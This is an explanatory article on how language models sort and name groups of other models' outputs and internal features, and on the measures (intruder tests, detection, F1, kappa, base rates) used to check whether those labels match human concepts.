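# Testing whether the concepts a language model finds in its own outputs match human categories

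## How a language model's outputs are sorted into named groups

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes answers, computer code and plans in response to instructions. Researchers who study how a model behaves often sort its outputs into groups and name each group, for example "checking an earlier result" or "refusing a request". They now use language models to do much of this sorting and naming. The names usually read well, but they may not match concepts that people, especially experts in the subject, would recognise. The tests researchers use to check this do not all measure the same thing.

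Researchers have a language model sort the outputs mainly because there are too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, built to find patterns in its users' conversations. Users of such models send millions of messages a day, more than any team of people could review, and many of those messages are private or distressing. Running the system on 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, leave even longer records. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 recorded runs, drew a sample of 27,803, and had a language model classify all 947,383 steps in the sample. A person who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 2,600 hours.

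Zhao and colleagues gave their model a fixed list of 46 kinds of action. A fixed list makes results easy to compare, but the model can't identify kinds of action that aren't on it. The alternative is to derive the groups from the data and name them afterwards. A group found this way, together with its name, is an induced concept. No person chose these concepts, so their match with human categories is in doubt.

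### Whose outputs, and who names them

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read conversations and list the values expressed in the assistant's replies. This comes close to a model describing its own outputs in the literal sense, because 91% of the sampled conversations came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude still worked only from the transcripts, as any other reader would.

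More often, one model describes another's outputs. The appendix of *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o described the reasoning of three other models, although the paper introduces its method as one in which a model explains the reasoning strategies in "its own responses".

Researchers can also name what they find inside the network. A language model computes by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers, and a neuron is roughly one position in such a list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey work in which one language model generates a short description, such as "legal clauses", of the texts that most strongly activate a neuron in another. They define a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned to represent.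 Naming a concept in this sense is a stronger claim than naming a group of similar sentences, because it describes the network as well as the text.

In an early example, *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) grouped words by the activations the words produced in five older language models, then asked ChatGPT for "a short and concise label" for each group. They named 39,000 groups this way. The earlier human effort they used for comparison covered 269 groups, all from the last layer of a single model.

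### The procedure on twelve sentences

Most of these projects follow one procedure, and a small invented case is enough to show it. Suppose a model has been solving school mathematics problems and writing out its reasoning. The first step is to collect the items, an item being the unit one wants to sort. It could be a whole answer or one action of an agent. Here it is a sentence:

1. The question asks for the train's average speed.
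2. 12 times 15 is 180.
3. Wait, let me check that multiplication.
4. We are told that the tank holds 60 litres.
5. Subtracting 40 from 180 leaves 140.
6. Putting x = 7 back into the equation gives 28, as it should.
7. Dividing both sides by 4 gives x = 7.
8. That seems too large, so I should look at the units again.
9. So what we really need is the number of ways to seat five guests.
10. Three tickets at 8 dollars each come to 24 dollars.
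11. Let me try the formula on a smaller case to be sure.
12. The problem gives two sides of the triangle.

A person would probably sort the sentences into three groups of four: restatements of the problem (1, 4, 9 and 12), calculations (2, 5, 7 and 10) and checks (3, 6, 8 and 11).

To do the same, a computer needs a measure of similarity. The usual one is based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a network trained to give similar texts similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has an obvious meaning. A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, the first high when a sentence is full of arithmetic and the second high when it casts doubt on earlier work. Sentence 2 might then be (0.9, 0.0) and sentence 3 might be (0.3, 0.9).

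The next step is clustering, which groups items that lie close together. The most common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, here three. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Agglomerative clustering instead starts with each item in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until the desired number remains. Both methods require a person or a formula to choose the number of clusters.

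Sentence 6 uses arithmetic to check something, so its group depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Suppose the sentence is at (0.6, 0.5), the centre of the calculations is at (0.9, 0.1), and the centre of the checks is at (0.3, 0.8). The sentence is 0.42 from the centre of the checks and 0.50 from the centre of the calculations, so it joins the checks by a small margin. An embedding that gave slightly more weight to the digits would put it with the calculations.

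A language model, called the labeller, then reads the members of each cluster, or a sample if there are too many, and writes a label with a name and usually a short description. For the cluster of sentences 3, 6, 8 and 11, it might write "Checking an earlier result". The full set of clusters and labels is the taxonomy. In larger projects, the labeller often groups the clusters into broader ones to form levels.

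The last step is to assign new items to the groups. For example, one can embed the sentence "Let me multiply 12 by 15 once more" and put it in the cluster with the nearest centre, or show a model the three labels and ask which fits. The two methods can disagree. The nearest centre may well be that of the calculations, while a reader of the labels would choose "checking". *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for sorting the steps of agents, describes the tradeoff. Assignment by embedding takes little compute and covers every step, but the category is then defined only by proximity. A language model can assign steps using the written definition instead, but this takes more compute per step, and the model has to run again whenever someone edits the taxonomy. A category can therefore have two sets of members, one assigned by distance and one by description, and much of the testing described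 in later sections compares them.

### A taxonomy built from internal activity

The most detailed example is the reasoning taxonomy that Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) present in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They study "thinking models", which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their nine models have between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The team wanted to list the kinds of step these models take without choosing the kinds in advance.

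They began with 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, and split the models' written reasoning into 430,122 sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Up to this point they followed the toy procedure on a larger scale, but instead of embedding each sentence's text, they recorded the model's activations at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averaged them. Each sentence thus became a point in the model's activation space, which has 1,536 dimensions in one of the smaller models.

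To find groups among these points they trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that breaks a list of activations into parts, called features, and then tries to rebuild the list from only a few of them. Write x for the averaged activations of a sentence. The network computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The network learns the weight tables W_enc and W_dec and the fixed offsets b_enc and b_dec. The first formula gives one number per feature, and TopK keeps the three largest in magnitude and sets the others to zero. The second formula uses those three to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the sentence's activations x. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂. Venhoff and colleagues allowed between 5 and 50 features, far fewer than sparse autoencoders usually have, so each feature has to account for a large share of the differences among sentences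 and can serve as a cluster.

Unlike k-means, this method lets a sentence belong to more than one group, which suits reasoning. In sentence 6 of the toy set, for example, a "calculating" feature and a "checking" feature could both be active. The researchers chose the sentence as the unit, assumed that one to three kinds of reasoning characterise most sentences, and capped the number of features. The data then determined what the features were, but these choices partly determined how many there were and how specific they could be.

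The team used o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to name the clusters. For each cluster, they gathered the 100 sentences on which the feature was most active and 100 drawn at random from the same cluster. Including random sentences is sensible because extreme cases alone tend to make a cluster look more uniform than it is. o4-mini had to write a title and a description of three or four sentences, covering what belongs in the category and what does not. Titles for the smallest model's clusters include "Answer Declarations", "Arithmetic Computation" and "Action Step Specification". "Determine the vacation liability:" is a typical member of the last category.

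Venhoff and colleagues argue that this step adds no top-down assumptions, since the sparse autoencoder, not the labeller, forms the categories. That seems right for which sentences belong to each cluster, but it is less clear for the names. They tell o4-mini in the prompt that the sentences belong together because of "their similar role or function in the reasoning process" and ask for the cognitive function they share. An optional part of the prompt lists five example categories. A labeller with those instructions will name a function even where the sentences share little more than a topic, such as physics formulas. The labeller also receives only the sentences, not the activations used to group them.

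The team had to choose among many candidate taxonomies. They tried six layers and ten cluster counts for each model, which makes 60 combinations, and had the labels written five times for each. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, acted as judge, the name used here for a language model that grades labels or decides which items fit them. It supplied three scores:

- consistency, or how well it could tell members from non-members with only the title and description to go on;
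- completeness, a rating from 0 to 10 of how well a sentence fits its assigned category, which is an indirect sign of whether categories are missing;
- independence, the share of pairs of categories that it rated as clearly distinct.

The average of the three guided the choice.

### Routes that use only the text

Few people outside a laboratory can record the activations of a commercial model, so most sorting uses only text. The simplest version is the flat pipeline in Dar's report, which embeds each step, runs k-means and has a model name each cluster from a small sample.

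Other projects have a model describe each text, then embed the description. In *Clio*, a model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user set, and the system clusters the answers. *TraceDance* (2026) applies the same idea to 20,000 sessions of two agents. One model writes a short phrase for each session's subject area and another for its type of task. K-means sorts each set of phrases into 20 clusters, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, names the clusters and checks that they are coherent. Huang and colleagues reduced 308,210 conversations to 3,307 distinct values, each a label of one to four words, and clustered the values into 266 groups, then 26, then 5.

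Having a language model describe each item before clustering helps group sentences by what they do. If the model describes sentence 6 as "verifies a solution by substitution", the digits disappear and the sentence is grouped with the checks. However, the clusters are then based on the model's phrases, so they can't reflect anything those phrases leave out. The method of Venhoff and colleagues differs in that no language model describes the sentences before the groups are formed.

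Lee and colleagues clustered criteria for classifying responses rather than the responses themselves. GPT-4o proposed 4,057 criteria for telling pieces of reasoning apart, each a pair of opposites such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". The researchers used agglomerative clustering to group these into six clusters and represented each cluster by its most central criterion. GPT-4o then wrote a detailed guide to both sides of each of the six criteria, and a model used the guides to place every response on one side or the other.

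A language model can also group outputs without embeddings. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that probes computers for security holes. A language model reads the agent's commands and the machine's replies in batches and proposes categories. In a second request it merges categories that mean the same thing, and in a third it assigns every step to one of the remaining categories. The method has no distance measure separate from the language model, so there is no independent grouping to check the names against.

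People sometimes revise the results at the end. Huang and colleagues reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or wrong. This presumably improved the taxonomy, but its names are no longer evidence of what a model produces on its own.

### The measures

Most of the numbers in this field come from a few measures. Suppose a judge sees the label "Checking an earlier result" and all twelve toy sentences, and has to pick the sentences that belong under that label. It picks 3, 8 and 9. Sentence 9 is a mistake ("what we really need" sounds like a correction), and the judge missed 6 and 11.

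Precision is the share of the judge's picks that are right, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the true members that the judge found, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge cannot score well by picking only one safe sentence.

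A score means little without its chance level, the score someone would get with no relevant knowledge. If the judge had said yes to all twelve sentences, its recall would have been perfect, its precision 4 in 12 and its F1 score 0.50, only slightly below the 0.57 it earned. In a test where half of the items are members, saying yes to everything earns 0.67. Whether an F1 score is good therefore depends on the proportion of members in the test.

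Tamkin and colleagues report that their system put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Random guessing is too weak a baseline when categories differ in size. For example, 31.4% of the value mentions that Huang and colleagues counted fall under "practical", the largest of their five top-level categories. Always answering "practical" would therefore be right 31.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing evenly among the five.

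A label may fit the sentences it was written from but not others, so a fair test uses held-out items, which the labeller has not seen.

When two people, or a person and a judge, rate the same items, neither holds the answer key, and the question becomes how far they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect if each rater gave the same proportion of yeses and noes but without regard to the items. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

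Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. Suppose two raters look at 100 labels, each judges that 90 of them fit, and they agree on 84. If each had said yes to 90% of the labels at random, they would both say yes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say no in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11. It is low because the raters hardly agree on the more important question of which labels are bad. Each rejected ten, but only two of those were the same.

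Kappa can still be high when raters give one answer far more often than the other. In the study by Mousi and colleagues, three raters found about nine in ten of ChatGPT's labels acceptable, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.71. Two raters who each say yes 90% of the time would have to agree on about 95% of items to reach that figure. The same three raters agreed less on whether an acceptable label was also precise, with a kappa of 0.34.

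### What "match" can mean

The claim that a model's concepts match human ones could mean any of five things, and a taxonomy can match human categories in one sense but not in another.

Whether a group is coherent depends only on its items, so it can be judged before anyone names the group. A cluster containing sentences 3, 8, 10 and 12 would be incoherent whatever its label.

The F1 score measures how well the sentences that fit a group's name match the group's members. The four checking sentences are a good group, but "Reasoning step" would be too broad a name for it because it fits all twelve sentences, and "Checking a multiplication" would be too narrow because it fits only sentence 3.

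It is easier for an expert to recognise a concept than to name it unaided. A mathematics teacher who sees a group of sentences labelled "checking" only has to agree with the label. In blind labelling, the teacher sees the sentences without the label and has to name the group, and could just as well write "second thoughts" or "algebra homework" as "checking".

Researchers can check whether a model's concepts match categories that people already use by comparing its taxonomy with lists made by psychologists, teachers and engineers. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares model-built categories for more than 7,500 agent runs against lists of failures that people had drawn up. Poor overlap is hard to interpret, because the model may have grouped things badly or may have found something real that nobody has a word for.

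Even if all twelve sentences were in the right groups, under names that any teacher would choose, the concepts might not describe what drives the model. A model might write "Wait, let me check" because it picked up the phrase from its training text, and the phrase might have no effect on the answer that follows. Grouping by activations comes closer to showing what drives the model than grouping by text does, but it does not settle the question. Venhoff and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder finds the directions that account for variation in a network's activity, which need not be the ones that cause its behaviour.

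## Whether a group holds together and its name picks out its members

A group is coherent if people can see what its members have in common before anyone names it. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes a list of words as coherent when a reader senses that the words together point to an identifiable category. A label is accurate if someone given only the label can tell the group's members from other items.

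A cluster can be coherent without having an accurate name, and vice versa. The four calculations in the toy set (2, 5, 7 and 10) are a coherent group, but the label "Multiplication" would be inaccurate, because a reader who had only the label would miss the subtraction in 5 and the division in 7.

Sentence 6 ("Putting x = 7 back into the equation gives 28, as it should") is a check, sentence 7 ("Dividing both sides by 4 gives x = 7") is a calculation, and sentence 12 ("The problem gives two sides of the triangle") is a restatement. Few readers would see what connects them, yet the label "Contains the word 'gives'" picks out exactly these three of the twelve sentences, for a perfect F1 score. A label can also do this by joining unrelated things with "or". "Mentions units or tickets" picks out exactly sentences 8 and 10, which have nothing else in common. A labeller can usually find a label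 like this for a mixed cluster, so a high accuracy score does not show that the cluster is a concept anyone would recognise.

### The intruder test

The simplest way to measure coherence is to ask people to rate it, usually on a three-point scale. But raters may apply the scale differently, and a generous rater can find a theme in almost anything. The intruder test instead gives people a question with a right answer. The tester draws four members of a cluster, adds one item from elsewhere, shuffles the five and asks which one does not belong, without showing anyone a label. For the checking group, the tester might show sentences 3, 6, 8 and 11 together with sentence 10, which is about the price of tickets. Someone who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

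Suppose a person finds the intruder in six sets out of ten. For someone guessing, the probability of exactly k correct answers is C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k sets from ten. Adding the probabilities for k = 6 to k = 10 gives 0.0064, so someone guessing would score six or more about 0.6% of the time.

A score of six out of ten is strong evidence against guessing if the tester picked the cluster in advance. It is weaker evidence if the tester tried every cluster in a taxonomy and reported the best result, because with 50 incoherent clusters there is about a 27% chance that at least one would score that high. Ten sets also give only a rough idea of how coherent a cluster is, since a score of six is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

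The test comes from research on topic models, which are statistical methods for finding themes in large collections of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and researchers usually present it as a list of its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) pointed out that researchers generally assumed, without testing, that these lists meant something to people. They showed people a topic's five most probable words mixed with one intruder and asked them to pick the intruder. Most people readily see that "apple" does not belong with "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The intruder had to be improbable in the topic being tested. It also had to be probable in another topic, because people might otherwise reject it just for being rare.

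Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight paid online workers answered each question. At the time, researchers mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in documents they had not been fitted to. The correlated topic model generally did best by that standard, but its topics did worst when people judged them. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the words that occurred in an unseen document had an average rank of 852 in its predictions, against 930 for the next best model (a lower rank is better). A method can therefore predict the words in a text well and still produce groups that people find hard to recognise.

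Chang and colleagues offer another possible explanation. The correlated topic model is designed to find topics that tend to occur together, so some of its intruders may have come from closely related topics and been harder to spot. The same could happen with a taxonomy of reasoning steps. If "checking a calculation" and "checking the units" were separate clusters, people would often miss an intruder from one among members of the other, even though both clusters are coherent. A low score can mean that a cluster is incoherent or that it closely resembles another cluster, and the tester has to check where the intruders came from to tell which.

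Wrong answers can also show which word doesn't fit a topic. One topic in the *New York Times* articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. At most one worker found the real intruder, a lower rate than the one in six expected from guessing, even though the topic was clearly about politics apart from "taxis".

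Researchers later moved the test from words to whole texts. *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021) describes a version with two tweets from one topic and one from another. With three items, a guess is right a third of the time, so guessing would produce six or more correct answers out of ten in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.6% with five items. Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only after accounting for chance.

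*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) points out that researchers have run word intrusion mainly on general text and rarely, if ever, on specialist text, partly because human answers are expensive. This gap matters for language models because many of their outputs concern technical subjects. Commands that probe a computer for the same weakness might seem unrelated to most people but clearly related to a security engineer. The paper also introduces topic word mixing, a task that tests whether people notice that a set of words mixes different topics. It measures how distinct the topics are, which word intrusion measures only indirectly.

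### Intruders among a network's features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the test to features that sparse autoencoders found in SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They wanted to know whether a feature made sense to people without relying on a model's description of it, because a poor description can make a clear feature look meaningless.

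A feature can be strongly active on some texts and barely active on others, so the researchers divided each feature's activations into ten bands by strength. For each question, they drew four short texts from one band and added an intruder, a text that activated some other feature but not this one. They highlighted the words that activated the feature in the four texts. In the intruder, they highlighted random words, about as many as in each of the other texts, so that the highlighting would not give the answer away. A reader may still spot the intruder because its highlighted words look arbitrary, without understanding what the other four texts have in common.

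People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activation bands. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, close to guessing. The participants were the paper's own authors, who know far more about such features than most readers. They saw only 10 to 20 questions for a typical feature, so the score for any single feature could easily be off by 12 percentage points or more.

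Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores were mostly lower than the human scores but rose and fell with them (a rank correlation of 0.85). For the language models too, intruders were easier to find when activation was strong. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest band than in the weakest, but it was above chance even in the weakest bands.

In a variation, all five texts activated the same feature, but one came from a different strength band. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, nobody could find the odd one out except by luck, which would be 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, found it 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest. With four weak texts and one strong one, its accuracy fell to about 13%. Perhaps the weak texts had so little in common that one of them looked more out of place than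 the strong one. For many features, the strongest examples have something in common that the weaker ones lack, so a label written from the strongest examples alone may describe only part of what the feature responds to.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large test of that year, which recruited 42 people with no stake in the result through a survey platform. The concepts came from a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed classes, which had learned them while sorting human writing such as hotel reviews, news articles and citations in scientific papers. During training, the team had used language models to check whether each concept was easy to describe and had adjusted the classifier accordingly. Participants saw four texts with highlighted passages and had to find the one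 that did not belong, so chance was 25%. On seven sets of texts, they found it 70% to 90% of the time for these concepts and 35% to 85% for those of three earlier methods.

The new method came first on all seven, but some of its leads were tiny. Each method produced 20 concepts per set of texts, and three people answered each question, so each percentage appears to rest on about 60 answers. On Twitter posts, the new method scored 87% and two of its rivals scored 85%, a difference of one answer.

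For the film reviews, participants found the intruder 90% of the time, even though only 65% of the concepts had a clear meaning by the team's own measure. If they had always succeeded on the clear concepts and guessed on the rest, they would have scored only about 74%. So they must have noticed something shared in groups that had no clear summary. It may have been a real concept that is hard to put into words, or just a similarity in the length or style of the highlighted passages. The intruder test can't show which, because it doesn't record how participants found the intruder.

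### Predicting membership from the label

A reader who has not seen the cluster tests the label by using it to decide which held-out items belong. The reader is usually a judge, and the question can take two forms.

The more common form is a yes/no question about each item. For features inside a network, researchers call this detection. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature from 40 texts that activated it. A judge then read the description and tried to identify which of 200 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did, and these came in equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, so the description had to fit weak examples as well as strong ones. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees texts with certain words marked and says whether the marked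 words are the ones that activate the feature.

Typical scores are well above chance but far from perfect. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested each feature on 50 texts that activated it and 50 that did not, so guessing would be right half the time. Detection accuracy averaged 67% to 76% for sparse autoencoder features across several models, and 78% to 84% for transcoder features. Transcoders are a related kind of network, trained to reproduce a model component's output from its input.

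Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of only 0.50 between how well people found intruders and the F1 score for detection on the same 56 features. Some of that mismatch could be noise, since people answered so few questions about each feature. But noise cannot explain most of it, because the same human scores had a correlation of 0.84 with a language model's results on the intruder test. Some features were recognisable but had poor labels, and others had labels that worked better than their coherence would suggest.

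In the other form of the test, the judge sees an item with every label in the taxonomy and picks the label that fits best. With 20 labels, a random guess is right 5% of the time; with 64, less than 2%. This also tests whether the labels are distinct. Suppose the taxonomy contained both "Checking an earlier result" and "Having second thoughts". A judge could correctly say that sentence 8 ("That seems too large, so I should look at the units again") fits either label. This form of the test would show the overlap every time, because the judge has to choose between the two. Yes/no questions would show it only if the sentences used as non-members of one cluster happened to come from the other.

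Making the judge choose a single label can also be unfair. Sentence 6 checks a result by calculating, and in the method of Venhoff and colleagues it could belong to both groups, but a judge who picked "calculation" would count as wrong if the answer key said "checking". The judge also needs a "none of these" option, or every item outside the taxonomy will get one of its labels anyway.

A shorter version of this test dates from the same time as the intruder test. Chang and colleagues showed people the title and opening lines of a document with four topics, three that the model rated as prominent in the document and one that it did not, and asked which topic did not belong. People's answers matched the model's ratings much more often on articles with one clear subject, such as the dance "Lindy Hop", than on "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. *Tell, Don't Show* (2025) adapts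 the test to passages of literature and requires the intruding topic to be a leading topic of at least one other document, because a junk topic would be too easy to reject.

Whichever form of test one uses, a label's score can depend heavily on which examples the test includes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated four such tests on about 250 features in each of two models, varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features rather than changes in the procedure. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, lasting differences accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. They regard anything under 50% as poor. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw did not reliably overlap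 with the top ten on the next.

Average scores did not show any of this. In the smaller model, the average for detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the descriptions made little difference either, and detection was still the steadiest of the four tests. So a prediction test with one draw of examples can support a claim about a whole taxonomy, such as "these labels are right about 70% of the time", but it is much weaker support for a claim that one particular label is good, unless someone has repeated the test with new examples.

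### When the category is rare

Most of these tests use as many members as non-members. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free text, also uses 50 of each. Members of real categories are much rarer. Venhoff and colleagues allowed at most 50 clusters, and if 50 clusters were equal in size, each would contain 2% of the items. This difference has a large effect on precision.

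Suppose a judge given only the label accepts 90% of the members (its recall) and 5% of the non-members (its false positive rate). In a balanced test with 100 of each, it accepts 90 members and 5 non-members, so its precision is 90 ÷ 95, or about 95%.

Now let the same judge use the same label on 10,000 items, of which 2%, or 200, are members. It accepts 180 of the 200 members. It also accepts 5% of the 9,800 non-members, which is 490 items. Precision is 180 ÷ 670, or about 27%. The judge is no worse than before, but almost three quarters of the items it puts in the category do not belong there. In general,

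precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of items that are members (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The F1 score falls from 0.92 to 0.41.

The problem is much worse for features inside a network. Paulo and colleagues (2024) note that less than 0.01% of texts activate a given feature. At 0.01%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2%, so about 998 of every 1,000 texts picked out by the label would not activate the feature.

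A balanced test can also favour the wrong label. Suppose a narrow label has 60% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, and a broad one has 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, half of items are members | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision, 2% of items are members | 71% | 16% |
| F1 score, 2% of items are members | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The broad label does much better on the balanced test but much worse at the realistic rate. A similar effect may bear on how labels should be written. In the same 2024 paper, labels written from the strongest examples were better at excluding non-members, while labels written from examples of every strength matched more of the members but were sometimes too broad. The labels written from examples of every strength scored higher on average, but in tests where half the texts were active. For features as rare as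 these, labels written from the strongest examples might often be better for searching a large body of text.

One remedy is to test on items in their natural proportions, but if only 2% are members, a tester would need about 5,000 items to get 100 members. Measuring recall and the false positive rate separately and putting them into the formula takes less work, but it requires many more non-members than most tests use. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would make no mistakes on 50 non-members 61% of the time, and a judge with a rate of 0.2% would make none 90% of the time. A test of that size can hardly distinguish the two judges, even though their precision would be 65% and 90% with a recall of 90% and a base rate of 2%.

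The choice of non-members also matters, because random ones are usually easy to reject. A sentence about the price of tickets clearly doesn't fit the label "Checking an earlier result", but a sentence in which the model rereads the question is harder to rule out, and a taxonomy of reasoning will contain many such sentences.

### Using labels to tell which model wrote a text

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, tested labels differently, by checking whether they help to identify the author of a text. Their method, LOT ("LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy"), compares two reasoning models at a time, without clustering. Llama 3.3 70B is given both models' written reasoning on the same question, is told which model wrote which, and proposes labels for the differences. The models have neutral codenames, such as "Omelet", so that Llama can't use prior information about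 them.

Llama then reads the reasoning on other questions and marks which labels apply. In the simpler version, it records whether each kind of behaviour occurs at all. In the more detailed version, it gives each sentence a label from the full list or "Not in Taxonomy", and the uses of each label are counted. Either way, each piece of reasoning becomes a list of numbers. A logistic classifier, a simple statistical model that gives each label a weight and adds up the results, uses these numbers to predict which of the two models wrote the reasoning. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the classifier makes a mistake during training, Llama rereads that pair and proposes more labels. This continues until 20 rounds pass without a new label or training reaches a set limit.

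The team applied LOT to 24,444 pieces of reasoning by 12 models on problems in mathematics, science and programming. LOT distinguished the smallest model in the Qwen3 family from the largest with an accuracy of 80% to 93%, and counting how often each behaviour occurred added 3% to 14%. Accuracy was lower for models closer in size. In these comparisons by size, LOT's labels did 11.7% better on average than researchers' fixed list of reasoning behaviours. On one set of mathematics problems, though, the researchers' list did about as well for the three mid-sized models.

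Some of the tests were small. The test set from a mathematics competition had only 15 questions, which makes 30 pieces of reasoning for each pair of models, so an accuracy of 80% means 24 correct guesses. The taxonomy was fairly stable. Five runs on the same pair of models, with different random starting points, produced 93 labels that fell into 17 themes, and most themes appeared in at least four runs.

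These results show that the labels, as Llama applies them, carry information about which model wrote a text, but not that the labels are accurate in the sense defined above. Suppose Llama marked "circular reasoning" on every text over a certain length, and one of the two models wrote longer texts. The label would help identify the author even if much of the reasoning it marked was not circular. Conversely, Llama might apply "restating the problem" perfectly, but if both models restate problems equally often, the label would be useless to the classifier. To test accuracy, a person or another model would have to apply the same definitions to the same sentences, and their answers would have to match Llama's. Chen and colleagues used Llama as the annotator throughout and say that the effect of this choice remains underexplored. They also note that LOT may miss real differences because it stops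 searching for labels once it has enough to tell the two models apart.

The team also used the labels as instructions. Four of the smaller Qwen3 models summarised their own reasoning on a set of hard science questions as a list of steps. They then added or removed steps of the kinds the labels had linked to right and wrong answers, and expanded the new list into full reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the models. The fourth lost more accuracy from the summarising than it gained from the changes. A label works as an instruction only if it conveys something a model can act on, which "circular reasoning" would not have done if it had only meant "long". But the improvement came from the edits as a whole, so it does not show that every label was right.

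### Labels that fit the same examples

A label can fit every example the labeller saw and still be wrong about the next one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Examining more emeralds before the date cannot show which prediction is right, because each green emerald fits both statements.

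The same thing happens with labels that nobody would call artificial. Suppose a labeller sees ten sentences from a cluster. In each one a model goes back over a result, and each one contains the words "let me check". "Checks a result" and "Contains the words 'let me check'" both describe all ten perfectly. They differ on other sentences:

| Sentence | Checks a result | Contains "let me check" |
|---|---|---|
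| Wait, let me check that multiplication. | Yes | Yes |
| Let me check what the question is asking for. | No | Yes |
| Putting x = 7 back into the equation gives 28, as it should. | Yes | No |
| 12 times 15 is 180. | No | No |

Only the middle two rows can show which label is right. A labeller that sees only members like the one in the first row has no evidence for choosing between the labels.

The model labelling the cluster will almost certainly choose "Checks a result". Goodman's answer to his puzzle was that people prefer "green" to "grue" because they have often used "green" successfully to make predictions, while nobody has done so with "grue". He called words like "green" entrenched. Language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to share these preferences. Their labels will therefore tend to name familiar human concepts whether or not the cluster follows one, so a label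 that sounds natural is only weakly supported by that fact.

Held-out items help to choose between two labels only if the labels disagree on some of them. If they disagree on 1% of all items, a random sample of 50 will contain none of those items 61% of the time, and both labels will get the same score. It is more efficient to think of a plausible rival label, find or write sentences that fit only one of the two, and see which sentences the method puts in the cluster. This still compares only the labels someone has thought of, and a third label could agree with the better one on every sentence in the test.

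In 2024, Paulo and colleagues published experiments on labelling features inside networks. Labels written from the examples that most strongly activated a feature described those examples well but became less accurate as activation weakened. The strongest examples had fitted both a narrow description and a broader one, and the labeller had chosen the narrow one. A test that used only strong examples would not have revealed the mistake.

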